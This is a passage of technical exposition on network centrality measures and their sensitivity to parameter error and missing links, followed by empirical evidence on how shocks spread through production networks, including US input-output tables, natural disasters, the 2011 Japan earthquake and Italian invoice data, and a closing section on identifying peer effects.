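In a regular network every player's reach is 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α is 0.90 and 20 when α is 0.95. A small error in α can therefore double the predicted effect of a shock. To find how such an error affects L in any network, differentiate L(I − αW) = I with respect to α:

(dL/dα)(I − αW) − LW = 0.

Moving LW to the other side and multiplying on the right by L gives

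dL/dα = LWL.

The product is easiest to read from right to left. A shock moves the players by the amounts in the rightmost L, and W turns these movements into the totals each player responds to. With a slightly higher α, everyone responds slightly more to those totals. The extra responses act like new shocks, which spread through the network as the leftmost L describes.

In a regular network, each column of W sums to one and each column of L sums to v, so each column of LWL sums to v². The slope is therefore v², which is 4 at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 0.9.

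| Estimate of α | Reach | Reach if the true α is 0.05 lower | Reach if the true α is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.67 | 20 |

Overestimating α also distorts the calculated reach more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true α is 0.9 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the calculated reach averages 13.3, while the true reach is 10.

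### When an error in α changes the ranking

An error in α cannot change the ranking in a regular network, since all players tie at every α. Elsewhere, some players' reach rises faster than others'. Because αWL = L − I, the slope of player r's reach is

(v_1 ℓ_1r + … + v_n ℓ_nr − v_r)/α.

In the three-player chain at α = 0.5, the rate at which centrality rises with α is 2 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 0 for player 3. Overestimating α favours players whose influence travels through others over players with many direct followers, and underestimating it does the reverse. This is why the top-ranked player in Parise and Ozdaglar's loop-free network changes as α rises.

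Some comparisons hold at any positive α. One player ranks at least as high as another if, at every length, the walks that start at the first have at least as much total weight as those that start at the second. In an example from Golub with seven players, some players have two links each. Of these, the ones in a densely linked cluster start more of the longer walks than the ones on a tail, so they have higher centrality at any positive α. Sadler (2022), in *Ordinal Centrality*, identifies the comparisons that hold in every equilibrium of every game of strategic complements. These compare players' actions, so they rank exposure rather than reach, and they can leave some pairs unranked.

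For the remaining pairs, the ranking is most sensitive at moderate values of α. *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* tests social, biological, computer and road networks and finds that α matters most between about 0.5 and 0.9 of its limit, 1/r(W). Below that range the ranking is close to a count of direct links, and above it to eigenvector centrality, especially among the top players. The order of the players therefore hardly changes near the limit, even though the size of a shock's effect is very uncertain there.

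As α rises, the ranking settles sooner when the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is wide. In a symmetric network, reach is a sum of eigenvector patterns, each with the multiplier 1/(1 − αλ), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and α is 0.09, the first pattern has a multiplier of 10. If the second eigenvalue is 5, its multiplier is only 1.8, and the first pattern largely determines the ranking. If the second eigenvalue is 9.5, its multiplier is 6.9, and α has to be much closer to its upper limit of 0.1 before the ranking settles. The gap is a less reliable guide in asymmetric networks. A loop-free network has a spectral radius of zero, so α has no upper limit and the rule of thumb does not apply.

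Rehm, Matar and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of the Katz parameter on node ranking*, studied a prototype NASA network whose ranking could affect decisions. It contains 99 medical conditions that might affect astronauts, and each link is the probability that one condition leads to another. A condition's score is the number of productive days a crew member would lose to the conditions that follow from it. Lowering α from 1 to 0.4 left the top two conditions in place and kept nine of the top ten. The ninth-ranked condition dropped out because much of its score came from walks of two and three steps.

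Rehm and colleagues also propose leaving two conditions unranked if their scores are within a chosen margin of error. The margin is useful when each score has its own error, but too cautious when a single error in α affects all of them. Suppose α in the chain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Player 1's reach is then between 1.56 and 1.96, and player 2's is between 1.4 and 1.6. The ranges overlap, yet player 1 ranks first at every α. A better check is to recompute the ranking at several plausible values of α. If two players change places, their reaches are equal at the α where they switch, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference if the true α is close to that value.

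### Missing links

Suppose the data omit a link by which player i responds to player j with weight 1. Restoring it raises the reach of every player r by

αv_i ℓ_jr/(1 − αℓ_ji),

where v and ℓ come from the incomplete network. The omission matters most when player i has a wide reach, and it lowers the measured reach of player j and of everyone who influences player j.

In the chain at α = 0.5, both links have the same weight, but omitting one changes the ranking more than omitting the other. Omitting player 3's response to player 2 lowers player 1's reach from 1.75 to 1.5 and player 2's from 1.5 to 1, so player 1 still ranks first. Omitting player 2's response to player 1 lowers player 1's reach from 1.75 to 1, which ties player 1, the most influential player in the true network, with player 3, the least influential.

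If each link is missing from the data with probability q, independently of the others, a walk through k different links remains in the data with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. In a loop-free network, no walk uses a link twice, so the average measured reach is exactly what the full network would give at an interaction strength of (1 − q)α. Missing links therefore bias the scores in the same direction as underestimating α.

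In Bonacich's hierarchy, where A has one subordinate, B, who has two, A's reach at α = 0.6 is 2.32 and B's is 2.2. If a quarter of the links are missing at random, the average scores fall to 1.86 for A and 1.90 for B. But A still ranks first in three samples out of four, because it has the higher score whenever the data include its link to B. When that link is missing, A appears to have no influence on the others. The player with the highest average score across many samples may therefore not be the one who ranks first in most of them.

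### Large networks with random links

In a large network with many links, chance errors in single links can cancel out. Dasaratha studies networks in which each pair of players forms a two-way link at random, with a probability that may depend on their groups or locations. Dasaratha examines whether someone who knows only these probabilities can work out the players' centralities by putting the probabilities into the matrix in place of the links and calculating as usual.

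Dasaratha proves that the calculated centralities are close to the true ones with high probability in large enough networks. The theorem requires α to stay below a fixed fraction of the limit and the largest eigenvalue of the probability matrix to grow faster than √(Δ log n), where Δ is the highest expected number of links of any player. The second condition roughly means that players have many links and nobody has far more than the rest.

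In simulations where every pair forms a link with probability ¼ and α is half its limit, the calculated centrality is 2 for everyone. Dasaratha measures the distance between the true and calculated centralities as the square root of the sum of squared errors. This distance averages 1.757 with 500 players and 1.744 with 1,000. Dividing by the square root of the number of players gives a typical error per player of 0.079 and 0.055, about 4% and 3% of the calculated value. The theorem limits only this typical error, so a few players may be much further off.

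The ranking can be wrong even when the errors in the scores are small. In these simulations the calculated scores are all equal, so they cannot be used to rank anyone. Calculated scores are more useful for comparing groups. Dasaratha's example is a school where two students of the same race are friends with probability 50% and two of different races with probability 25%. If the school has 600 students in one group and 400 in the other, and α is again half its limit, the calculated reach is 2.05 in the larger group and 1.90 in the smaller. Chance differences in who befriends whom change a student's reach by about 0.04 in either direction. Ranking a random student from the larger group above one from the smaller is therefore right more than 99% of the time, but two students from the same group have the same calculated reach and cannot be ranked this way. In a school of 100 with the same proportions,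 the chance differences are about three times as large, and the comparison between groups is right only about 80% of the time.

The result can fail when the network has a hub. In one of Dasaratha's counterexamples, one player links to each of the others with probability ½, and everyone else has few links. About half the players have a link to the hub, but we can't tell which ones from the probabilities alone. That link can raise a player's reach by up to a third, however large the network is.

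Eigenvector centrality also requires the two largest eigenvalues to be well apart. Suppose there are two equal groups with almost no links between them. Everyone has the same eigenvector centrality when it is calculated from the link probabilities. In an actual network, chance usually makes one group slightly more connected, and if no link joins the groups, that group has all the eigenvector centrality and the other has none. Reach changes only slightly in this case as long as α is well below its limit, so it is the safer measure when the links are uncertain.

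When people average their friends' opinions, the rows of W sum to one, and the matrix is usually asymmetric even if every friendship is mutual. *Centrality in Normalized Stochastic Networks* studies this case, again for an analyst who has only probabilistic information about the links.

### What a planner can do with a noisy matrix

Golub describes a planner whose data may be too poor to rank individual players but can still support a good policy. Many firms sell different goods, and each sets its own price. A matrix M shows how the demand for each good changes with the price of every other good, and its diagonal entries are −1. If costs change, equilibrium prices change by (I − M)⁻¹ times the change in costs, so M has the role of αW. The planner observes M only with random errors and wants to use subsidies and taxes to raise economic surplus, the gains to firms and consumers minus the cost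 to the budget.

Suppose a price rise of one unit for any good lowers the demand for every other good by 0.1, and each measured effect has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 42% of the measured effects then have the wrong sign. Inverting I − M directly would amplify these errors. With many firms, some eigenvalues of the noisy matrix fall very close to 1, which makes I − M nearly singular, so the calculated effects can be huge and have the wrong sign.

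The pattern common to all the goods is much easier to recover. Its eigenvalue adds up small effects across every firm, so it grows in proportion to the number of firms. The largest eigenvalue of the error matrix grows only with the square root of that number, because the errors partly cancel.

| Number of firms | Size of the common pattern's eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue of the errors |
|---|---|---|
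| 100 | 10.9 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000.9 | about 100 |

The Davis–Kahan theorem uses this comparison to bound the error in an estimated pattern. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match), the error is at most twice the size of the noise divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue. With 10,000 firms the bound is 0.2. With 100 firms it is 2, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

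The authority can then choose subsidies that follow the recovered pattern and ignore the rest. Here it would subsidise all the goods equally. Making any good cheaper raises demand for the others, so the policy works even if the authority doesn't know which pairs are most strongly connected.

An intervention along a pattern with eigenvalue λ produces a surplus of |λ|/(1 + |λ|) for each pound spent, net of the subsidy's cost. For the common pattern with 10,000 firms, that is almost a pound. The patterns that the authority can recover therefore also produce the most surplus per pound. Golub calls this a remarkable coincidence, and notes that under some other definitions of surplus the recoverable patterns matter least.

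*Robust Market Interventions* (2024) also requires the quantities sold before the intervention to have a substantial component along the recoverable patterns. Otherwise the authority could identify a pattern accurately and still gain almost nothing. When both conditions hold and the market is large enough, the result guarantees a policy that very probably yields at least some fixed amount of surplus per pound spent, but it does not provide a ranking of the firms.

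### Players who misjudge the game

The players themselves can also be wrong about the network or the shocks. Ferguson and colleagues let each player form a separate model of the game, calculate its Nash equilibrium and carry out their own part of it. They define the game-to-real gap as a player's actual cost minus the cost that the player predicted. In terms of payoffs, it is the predicted payoff minus the actual one. With the linear-quadratic payoff, player i's gap is

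x_i × α × (the sum over j of w_ij times the amount by which player i overestimated x_j).

The gap measures how wrong a player's prediction of her payoff was, which can be very different from how much she lost by acting on it. Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that the department has relieved Karim of some teaching. She works 15.625 hours and expects him to work 15.25, but he works 14. She predicted a payoff of 122.07 and receives 112.30, so her gap is 15.625 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 9.77. Had she known the truth, she would have worked 15 hours and received 112.5. Her mistake lowered her payoff by only about 0.2, and the rest of the gap is payoff she could not have received anyway.

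Ferguson and colleagues' example has ten players, each with a standalone level of 1, connected by two-way links of strength 0.25. Player 5 has the highest Bonacich centrality and is linked to player 4 and to five players who have no other links. Player 4 is also linked to players 1, 2 and 3, and player 3 is linked to players 1 and 2. Player 4 mistakenly believes that one other player has received an extra shock of one unit, while everyone else forecasts correctly.

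| Player about whom player 4 is wrong | That player's reach | Effect of that player's shock on player 4 | Player 4's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 5 | 5.00 | 0.583 | 3.111 |
| Player 3 | 3.75 | 0.688 | 3.738 |

(Ferguson and colleagues print 3.783 for player 3, but their formula gives 3.738, so two digits have probably changed places.)

The gap is larger for the less central player because it depends on a single entry of L. If player 4 is wrong only about a unit shock to player k, the gap is (x_4 + ℓ_4k)ℓ_4k, where x_4 is player 4's action under a correct forecast, here 4.75. Much of player 5's total effect falls on the five outer players and does not enter this gap. Player 3 has a smaller total effect but a larger effect on player 4, partly through players 1 and 2.

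A planner who wants to know whose shock will change total activity the most should still use reach and choose player 5. But player 4, when deciding whose circumstances to investigate before making plans, would do better to ask about player 3.

Ferguson and colleagues prove that even tiny disagreements can produce an arbitrarily large gap in a suitably chosen network. The gap becomes large when I − αW is close to having no inverse. In the ring of three players, suppose player 1 believes that player 3's standalone level is 1.01 when everyone's is really 1. The gap is 0.011 at α = 0.5 and 33.4 at α = 0.99. But for a given network and given shocks, the gap shrinks towards zero as the players' forecasts converge, and Ferguson and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to the largest disagreement.

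Disagreements about the network can have the same effect. If players differ only in the α they assume, the gap for small differences depends on LWL, the matrix that describes how L changes with α. Larger differences can leave a player with a payoff well below both the predicted one and the best one available. In a regular network with standalone levels of 1, suppose one player responds to others with a strength of 0.95 and assumes that everyone does, while all the others respond with 0.90 and assume the same of everyone. The first player chooses 20 and expects the others to choose 20, but they choose 10. The player's predicted payoff is 200 and the actual payoff is 10. A player who knew what the others would choose would have chosen 10.5 and received about 55.

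## Do shocks to single firms and industries move a whole economy as the measure predicts?

In late 2008 Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked the US Senate to support his company's main rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. He argued that the three firms shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford's production within days, if not hours. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) contrast his argument with the view that had long prevailed in macroeconomics. On that view, trouble in one firm or industry hardly affects the whole economy, because shocks to its hundreds of industries mostly cancel out. If n unlinked industries of equal size face independent shocks with standard deviation σ, the average shock has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 5% of σ for 400 industries.

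### From production to log GDP

Suppose each of n industries makes one product, using labour and the products of the others. The handbook chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes the Cobb-Douglas form of production, in which the logarithm of industry i's output X_i is

log X_i = constant + α log A_i + (1 − α) log l_i + α(w_i1 log X_i1 + … + w_in log X_in).

Here A_i is the industry's productivity, l_i is its labour and X_ij is the amount of product j that it uses. The interaction strength α is the share of costs spent on inputs other than labour, and w_ij is product j's share of that spending, so each row of W sums to one. Firms take prices as given, so they are not playing a game, but their outputs obey the same equations as the players' actions.

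With this form of production, an industry always spends the fraction αw_ij of its revenue on product j and the fraction 1 − α on wages, whatever the prices. Competition leaves no profits, so the whole of GDP goes to workers, who in this model divide their spending equally among the n products. Industry i's sales, s_i, are what consumers and other industries spend on its product:

s_i = GDP/n + α(w_1i s_1 + … + w_ni s_n).

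Dividing both sides by GDP/n gives exactly the equation for reach, so s_i = v_i × GDP/n.

Since the sales of any two industries are always in the same ratio, each buyer always gets the same fraction of a product. If the output of steel falls by 10%, everyone who uses steel gets 10% less of it. Each industry's labour also stays the same. We can therefore replace log X_ij with log X_j plus a constant. Writing x_i for the change in log output and ε_i for the change in log productivity,

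x_i = α(w_i1 x_1 + … + w_in x_n) + αε_i,

and so x = αLε. Consumers also get a fixed fraction of each product, and log GDP, after correcting for prices, changes by the average of the x_i. Adding up the columns of L gives

change in log GDP = (α/n)(v_1 ε_1 + … + v_n ε_n).

In a ten-industry star with α = 0.5, the hub has a reach of 11 and every other industry has a reach of 1. If ε is −0.1 for the hub, log GDP falls by 0.055, which means GDP falls by about 5%. The same shock to an outer industry lowers log GDP by 0.005.

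### Sales already contain the ranking

Sales figures alone would give the same ranking. The hub's sales are 110% of GDP and each outer industry's are 10%. Total sales are twice GDP because they include a product's value again each time it becomes part of another product, while GDP includes only what consumers buy. As Hulten's theorem implies, the formula for log GDP weights each shock by the industry's sales as a share of GDP, v_i/n. The formula also multiplies each shock by α because a 1% rise in A_i raises output from given inputs by only α%.

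Papers differ in where the shock enters production, which changes the size of the effects but not their ranking. In *Production Networks: A Primer* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019), productivity raises output one for one, so the factor multiplying v_i is 1/n. In the 2012 paper, productivity raises only labour's contribution, so the factor is (1 − α)/n. That paper uses α for labour's share, which is 1 − α here.

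If sales reveal the ranking, a list of sales is enough to predict GDP, although the network explains why some industries sell so much more than others. An economy without any links could have equally unequal sales, simply because consumers spend more on some products. A shock to its largest industry would move GDP without moving any other industry. The network model differs by predicting which other industries will move. Acemoglu's (2014) lecture slides, *Networks*, give the example of a star, where every industry should rise and fall with the hub but, once we allow for the hub, not with the others. In a ring, each industry should move with its supplier.

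The model also predicts the direction in which shocks travel. A fall in productivity harms an industry's customers, their customers and so on, but not its suppliers. The industry's price rises just enough to offset the fall in its output, so its revenue and its spending on inputs stay the same. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi trace this result to three assumptions: Cobb-Douglas production and preferences, labour as the only input that is not itself produced, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. A change in demand travels only to suppliers, because prices relative to wages depend only on productivity and so do not change for customers.

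In other models, an industry's sales can be a poor measure of its importance. In Baqaee's *Cascading Failures in Production Networks* (2018), an industry's importance depends on its role as a buyer as well as a supplier, and on how competitive each industry is. In a basic calibration, shocks to labour productivity make total output three times as volatile as they would under perfect competition.

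### How much the shocks add up to

Suppose the ε_i are independent, each with standard deviation σ. The variances then add up, and the standard deviation of log GDP is

(α/n) σ √(v_1² + … + v_n²).

The average of the v_i is always 1/(1 − α) when the rows of W sum to one, so only their inequality can differ between networks with the same n and α. If c is the standard deviation of the v_i divided by their average, the formula becomes

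σ × α/(1 − α) × √(1 + c²)/√n.

In a regular network, c is zero and the old argument holds. With n = 100 industries and α = 0.5, log GDP has a standard deviation of 0.10σ. In a star network with the same n and α, the hub has a reach of 101 and each of the other 99 industries has a reach of 1, so the standard deviation of log GDP is 0.51σ.

| Number of industries, α = 0.5 | Regular network | Star |
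|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316σ | 0.570σ |
| 100 | 0.100σ | 0.507σ |
| 10,000 | 0.010σ | 0.500σ |

The star is the most volatile network possible under these assumptions. Every v_i is at least 1 and their total is fixed, so the sum of their squares is largest when all industries but one are at 1 and that one has the remainder. The number of links makes no difference. A ring has very few links and a complete network has as many as possible, but they are equally volatile because both are regular.

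Real economies lie somewhere between the regular network and the star. To find out how quickly their volatility falls as n grows, the 2012 paper uses the first terms of the series for reach:

v_i = 1 + αd_i + α²q_i + …

Here d_i, the degree, is the sum of column i of W and measures how much other industries rely on i directly. The second-order degree, q_i, is the sum of column i of W² and measures how much they rely on i through one intermediary. No term is negative, so the first few terms give a lower bound on each v_i and therefore on volatility. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that volatility cannot fall faster than (1 + CV)/√n, where CV is the standard deviation of the degrees divided by their average. As a partial converse, they prove that volatility falls at the rate 1/√n if no industry's degree grows without limit as n rises and intermediate inputs are not too large a share of costs.

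Degrees alone can understate volatility. In one of the paper's examples, here with 100 industries and α = 0.5, ten industries have a degree of 10 and the other ninety have a degree of zero. If each of the ten supplies itself and nine of the ninety, all ten have a reach of 11 and volatility is 0.18σ. If instead one of the ten supplies all ten, including itself, and the other nine divide the ninety among them, the degrees are the same, but the first industry has a reach of 56 and volatility is 0.30σ. With 10,000 industries, of which 100 have a degree of 100 and the rest zero, the same two arrangements give volatilities of 0.05σ and 0.25σ. The second arrangement resembles Mulally's car industry, where important firms depend on the same suppliers.

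### The American input-output tables

Acemoglu and colleagues applied these results to US input-output tables for 1972 to 2002, which divide the economy into 417 to 529 industries. Intermediate inputs averaged 55% of the value of production, and most industries were fairly close to that average. Industries varied far more in their importance as suppliers. Management of companies, wholesale trade and real estate had the highest first-order and second-order degrees.

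The largest degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the proportion of industries with a degree above k is proportional to k^−β. β is estimated at 1.38, so each doubling of k divides the number of industries above it by about 2.6. Second-order degrees are distributed even more unequally, with an exponent of 1.18. If a power law with β between 1 and 2 still holds as n grows, volatility falls no faster than n^(−(β − 1)/β). (Strictly, the bound applies to any slightly faster rate.) The second-order degrees give the stronger bound, n^(−0.15). Dividing the economy into 100 times as many industries would then at most halve volatility, instead of cutting it to a tenth.

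The exponent's standard error is about 0.16 in most years, so the data are compatible with a true value of 1.5, which would let volatility fall as fast as n^−0.33. A comparison within the tables supports the slower rate. Under the old argument, going from 84 industries to 483 in the 1972 tables should have reduced volatility by 58%. The reduction computed from the tables was 29%, close to the 23% that n^−0.15 implies.

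Acemoglu and colleagues also roughly estimated the effect on GDP. Productivity in 459 manufacturing industries had an average standard deviation of 5.8% between 1958 and 2005. Manufacturing was about a fifth of GDP, so they treated the whole economy as having five times as many industries, or 2,295. In a balanced network, GDP would vary by only about 0.1%. Multiplying 5.8% by 2,295^−0.15 instead gives 1.8%, close to the actual figure of about 2% for US GDP.

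They call such calculations merely suggestive, and the agreement depends on a shortcut. The theorem describes how fast volatility falls as the number of industries grows, but the calculation uses n^−0.15 as the level of volatility. For the 474 industries of 1997, that would give 0.40σ, while the value computed from the table is 0.09σ. However, 0.09σ understates the effect of shocks to measured productivity, because it applies to shocks to labour's contribution. Measured productivity affects the contribution of all inputs, so its effect on GDP is larger by a factor of about 1/0.45. If we start from 0.09σ, make this correction and use the exponent only to go from 474 industries to 2,295, volatility is about 0.9%. A regular network would give 0.3% on the same basis. Independent shocks to industries could therefore account for about half of the observed volatility, which is less than the original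 estimate but still substantial.

The calculation assumes the model is correct, so it does not test whether shocks spread. The same volatility could arise in an economy where firms are not linked but their sales are just as unequal. Testing whether shocks spread requires shocks with a known origin and data on the firms linked to those hit first.

### When a disaster hits a supplier

Natural disasters provide shocks to individual firms, because they hit some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their business. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) uses 41 American disasters between 1980 and 2013, each of which did more than a billion dollars of damage. Listed US companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, and Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to identify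 who supplied whom. They counted a supplier as hit if the disaster struck the county of its headquarters. They left out pairs of firms with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, to avoid confusing the effects of disrupted supplies with direct damage to the customer.

Sales growth at the suppliers fell by around 4 percentage points. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of about 10%, with the largest fall a year after the disaster. Customers also lost about 1% of their stock market value, so investors did not think the sales were only postponed. Disasters at the locations of former or future suppliers had no such effect, which makes it unlikely that the disasters harmed customers in some other way, such as by reducing demand in a region where suppliers and customers both sold goods.

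The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the Cobb-Douglas model. These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, so a 4% fall in a supplier's output should lower a customer's output by about 0.1%. The customer's sales should not change relative to GDP, since higher prices would offset lower output. The measured fall in sales was at least twenty times as large as the predicted fall in output. Barrot and Sauvagnat could not separate prices from quantities at the firm level, but they also found significant falls in real output at the industry level.

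Customers' sales seem to have suffered because they could not replace what they had lost. When the supplier made differentiated goods, rather than goods with a standard market price, the customer's sales growth fell by 5 percentage points. For other suppliers, the fall was 0.2 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Classifying suppliers by research spending or patents gave a similar but weaker contrast.

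Sales growth at other suppliers of the same customer fell too, by 3.8 points, although the disaster had not touched them and they had no known link to the supplier it hit. In the Cobb-Douglas model a productivity shock never travels back up to suppliers, so this effect should be zero. A fall makes sense if inputs are strong complements in production, since a car maker that has run out of gearboxes stops buying tyres. Barrot and Sauvagnat compared their results with a model that lets the ease of substitution vary. Even with almost no substitution, it predicted that customers would lose 0.3 points of growth for each point that the supplier lost, and that fellow suppliers would lose 0.5. In the data, customers lost about 0.5 points and fellow suppliers about 0.95.

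Barrot and Sauvagnat calculate that each dollar of sales lost by a supplier was associated with $2.40 of lost sales among its customers. This figure does not estimate the supplier's reach, because it covers only direct customers large enough to appear in the data and adds up sales, which count the same product more than once.

Barrot and Sauvagnat's evidence therefore covers one step down the supply chain, and one step down followed by one step up. It provides little information about longer walks. In a second dataset, they found a negative effect from disasters that hit a supplier's supplier, but it was not statistically significant.

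### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a much larger data set to follow a shock further. They studied Japan's earthquake of March 2011, which led to a tsunami and the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. A credit reporting agency had recorded the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms, including almost all those with more than five employees. Carvalho and colleagues used these records to count the supplier or customer links between each firm and the disaster area, then compared its sales growth over the following year with that of more distant firms.

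| Position relative to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Firms further away showed similar but smaller effects. This is good evidence that shocks spread beyond immediate partners and weaken on the way, as they do in the Neumann series. However, each figure is an average over all firms at a given distance, whether they bought a tenth of their inputs from the disaster area or almost none, so it does not directly estimate the entries of L.

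The effects on suppliers again contradict the simplest model. An earthquake destroys buildings and machines, and a factory without machines has little use for parts. Carvalho and colleagues therefore built a model in which firms also use capital and can substitute between inputs to varying degrees. From the sales data, they estimated that intermediate inputs are complements to labour and capital but weak substitutes for one another. Barrot and Sauvagnat instead inferred that intermediate inputs are strong complements to one another. The two studies used very different samples, since the American study covers listed companies and their major customers, while the Japanese study also includes small private firms.

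In the estimated model, the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Removing all links between firms inside and outside the disaster area reduced the loss to 0.21 points, so more than half of it came through those links. Growth actually fell by 0.43 points that year, but this only weakly supports the model, because Japan's growth rate had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the preceding decade and many other things could have moved it by half a point. The network's contribution to the fall in GDP is therefore an estimate from the model, unlike the falls in sales at one and two steps, which were measured.

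Carvalho and colleagues also used the model to forecast the effect of an earthquake in Tokai, a manufacturing region at the centre of many Japanese supply chains. They estimate a more than 10% chance, over thirty years, of an earthquake there that would lower growth by as much as 2.17 percentage points.

### Shocks that run up and down between industries

Studies of disasters follow shocks from firm to firm, usually for one or two steps. Industry data allow a test that uses the whole Leontief matrix, because national input-output tables give an estimate of every w_ij. An economist can use L to calculate how exposed each industry is to shocks elsewhere, then check whether the more exposed industries grew more slowly.

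*Networks and the Macroeconomy* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) traces four kinds of shock through US industries. It treats competition from Chinese imports and changes in federal spending as demand shocks, and changes in productivity and foreign patenting as supply shocks. The demand shocks spread mainly to suppliers and the supply shocks mainly to customers, as the Cobb-Douglas model predicts. In total, the network effects were larger than the direct effects on the industries where the shocks began.

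This is stronger evidence for the direction of influence than for the full inverse. An industry heavily exposed through direct links is usually also heavily exposed through longer walks, so a measure built from L could predict well even if only the direct links mattered. When α is 0.55 and the rows of W sum to one, walks of two or more steps make up 55% of the total indirect effect. Testing whether these longer walks matter requires comparing a measure based on L with one based on W alone.

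Acemoglu's slides describe such a comparison for Chinese imports. The effects on customers were large, and larger with the full Leontief inverse than with direct links only, which is evidence that shocks also spread along longer walks. But the effects on suppliers were unstable. This fits poorly with the later paper, which treats the same kind of shock as a fall in demand that should mainly affect suppliers. Import competition may be a mixed case, because it takes customers away from American producers and also gives the firms that buy from them a cheaper alternative.

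The results for industries also differ from those for firms. Among industries, the direction of spread is close to the Cobb-Douglas prediction, whereas the damage to firms hit by disasters spread to both their suppliers and their customers. Part of the reason may be that an industry can replace one damaged firm's output with another's, even when the firm's own customers cannot do so in time. The Leontief matrix of an input-output table is therefore more credible for shocks to whole industries than for the loss of a single specialised supplier, whose sales can badly understate its importance.

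### Invoices from a whole country

The newest data show a nearly complete network of firms. *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (2026) uses the electronic invoices that Italian firms have had to send through the tax office since 2019. Excluding sole traders, consumers and public bodies, the data cover 1.64 million firms and 59 million links, worth €1,689 billion in a year. The average firm has 36 suppliers, compared with 1.4 in Barrot and Sauvagnat's main sample, which was lower because smaller links went unreported.

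The study calculates five measures of centrality and finds that a few firms score far higher than the rest. Utility companies are the most influential when links are weighted by invoice value. Such inequality between firms would keep volatility high in the 2012 model. The study infers that the economy would be vulnerable to shocks to its most central firms but resilient to shocks that hit firms at random.

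That inference assumes that centrality measures a shock's effect, which the study does not test. It describes the links between firms in a single year and does not follow any shock along them. The distances it reports do matter for designing a test, however. Two Italian firms are less than four steps apart on average, and almost all pairs are within six. If Japan's network is similar, the distant firms in the earthquake study were only a few steps from the disaster. Comparing near firms with distant ones would then miss any loss that both groups shared, and so understate the total effect. Although the study adds the quarters together, the Italian records give the value of trade between each pair of firms for every quarter, so economists could use them to track the effects of a flood or a factory fire through the network.

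## Does the ranking find the most influential people and groups in field data and experiments?

Economists can read both α and W from input-output tables. A list of friendships shows who is linked to whom but not how strongly people respond to their friends, so researchers have to infer α from behavior.

### Why friends' actions move together

Suppose Ruth's and Karim's standalone levels vary from week to week, independently and by similar amounts. Ruth adds half an hour for each extra hour that Karim works. But a regression of her hours on his overstates her response, giving a slope of 0.78 instead of 0.5, because some of his extra hours are responses to hers.

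We can avoid this problem by using Karim's lighter teaching load, which raised his hours by 1.25 and Ruth's by 0.625. Dividing the second number by the first gives Ruth's true response, which is 0.5 hours for each extra hour Karim works. Economists call a variable like the teaching load an instrument. It must change Karim's hours, and it must affect Ruth's hours only through his.

Two other obstacles would remain even if people didn't respond to each other. People tend to choose friends who are like themselves, so two students who like maths may both get good marks without either helping the other. Friends also share surroundings, such as a good teacher or a noisy classroom.

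A friend's characteristics can also matter directly. For example, a pupil may get help from a friend's well-educated parents, however hard the friend works. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, separate this effect from the effect of the friend's actions, following the economist Charles Manski. As in the call centre, a shock spreads only through responses to actions.

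### Friends' friends as instruments

Suppose pupil 2 responds to pupil 1, and pupil 3 responds to pupil 2, both with α = 0.5. A tutor raises pupil 1's standalone level by 2 hours of study a week. Pupil 1 also passes on the tutor's notes, which raises pupil 2's standalone level by 0.4 hours. Pupil 1 then studies 2 more hours a week, pupil 2 studies 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.4 more hours, and pupil 3 studies 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 more hours.

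Dividing pupil 2's increase by pupil 1's gives 0.7, which is too high because it includes the effect of the notes. Dividing pupil 3's increase by pupil 2's gives the correct 0.5. Pupil 1's tutor works as an instrument because pupil 3 has no link to pupil 1, so the tutor can affect pupil 3 only through pupil 2's hours. Lindquist and colleagues used co-workers' co-workers in the same way in the call centre.

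The method requires, among other things, that the tutor change what pupil 2 does. If the notes saved pupil 2 exactly one hour of study, the two effects would cancel, leaving no change to trace to pupil 3.

The links must also vary enough. If pupils respond equally to everyone else in their class, and all classes are the same size, the data can be used to estimate only two effects of a tutor, one on the tutored pupil and one on each classmate. These two effects are not enough to determine three unknowns: α, the tutor's direct effect on the pupil, and the direct effect on classmates. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that classes of two different sizes are enough, as is any network in which someone has a friend of a friend to whom they do not respond directly.

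Researchers can remove the effect of shared surroundings, or anything else that affects a whole network equally, by comparing people only with others in the same network, but this loses some of the information. The method still works if the network contains two people at least three links apart, but it fails in a star, where nobody is more than two links from anyone else.

The hardest requirement is that friendships must not depend on unmeasured traits that also affect behaviour. Popular students, for example, may seek one another out and also join more clubs, for reasons that surveys don't record. A student then resembles their friends' friends in ways that affect the student's own behaviour. Bramoullé and colleagues warn that their method gives wrong answers in that case.

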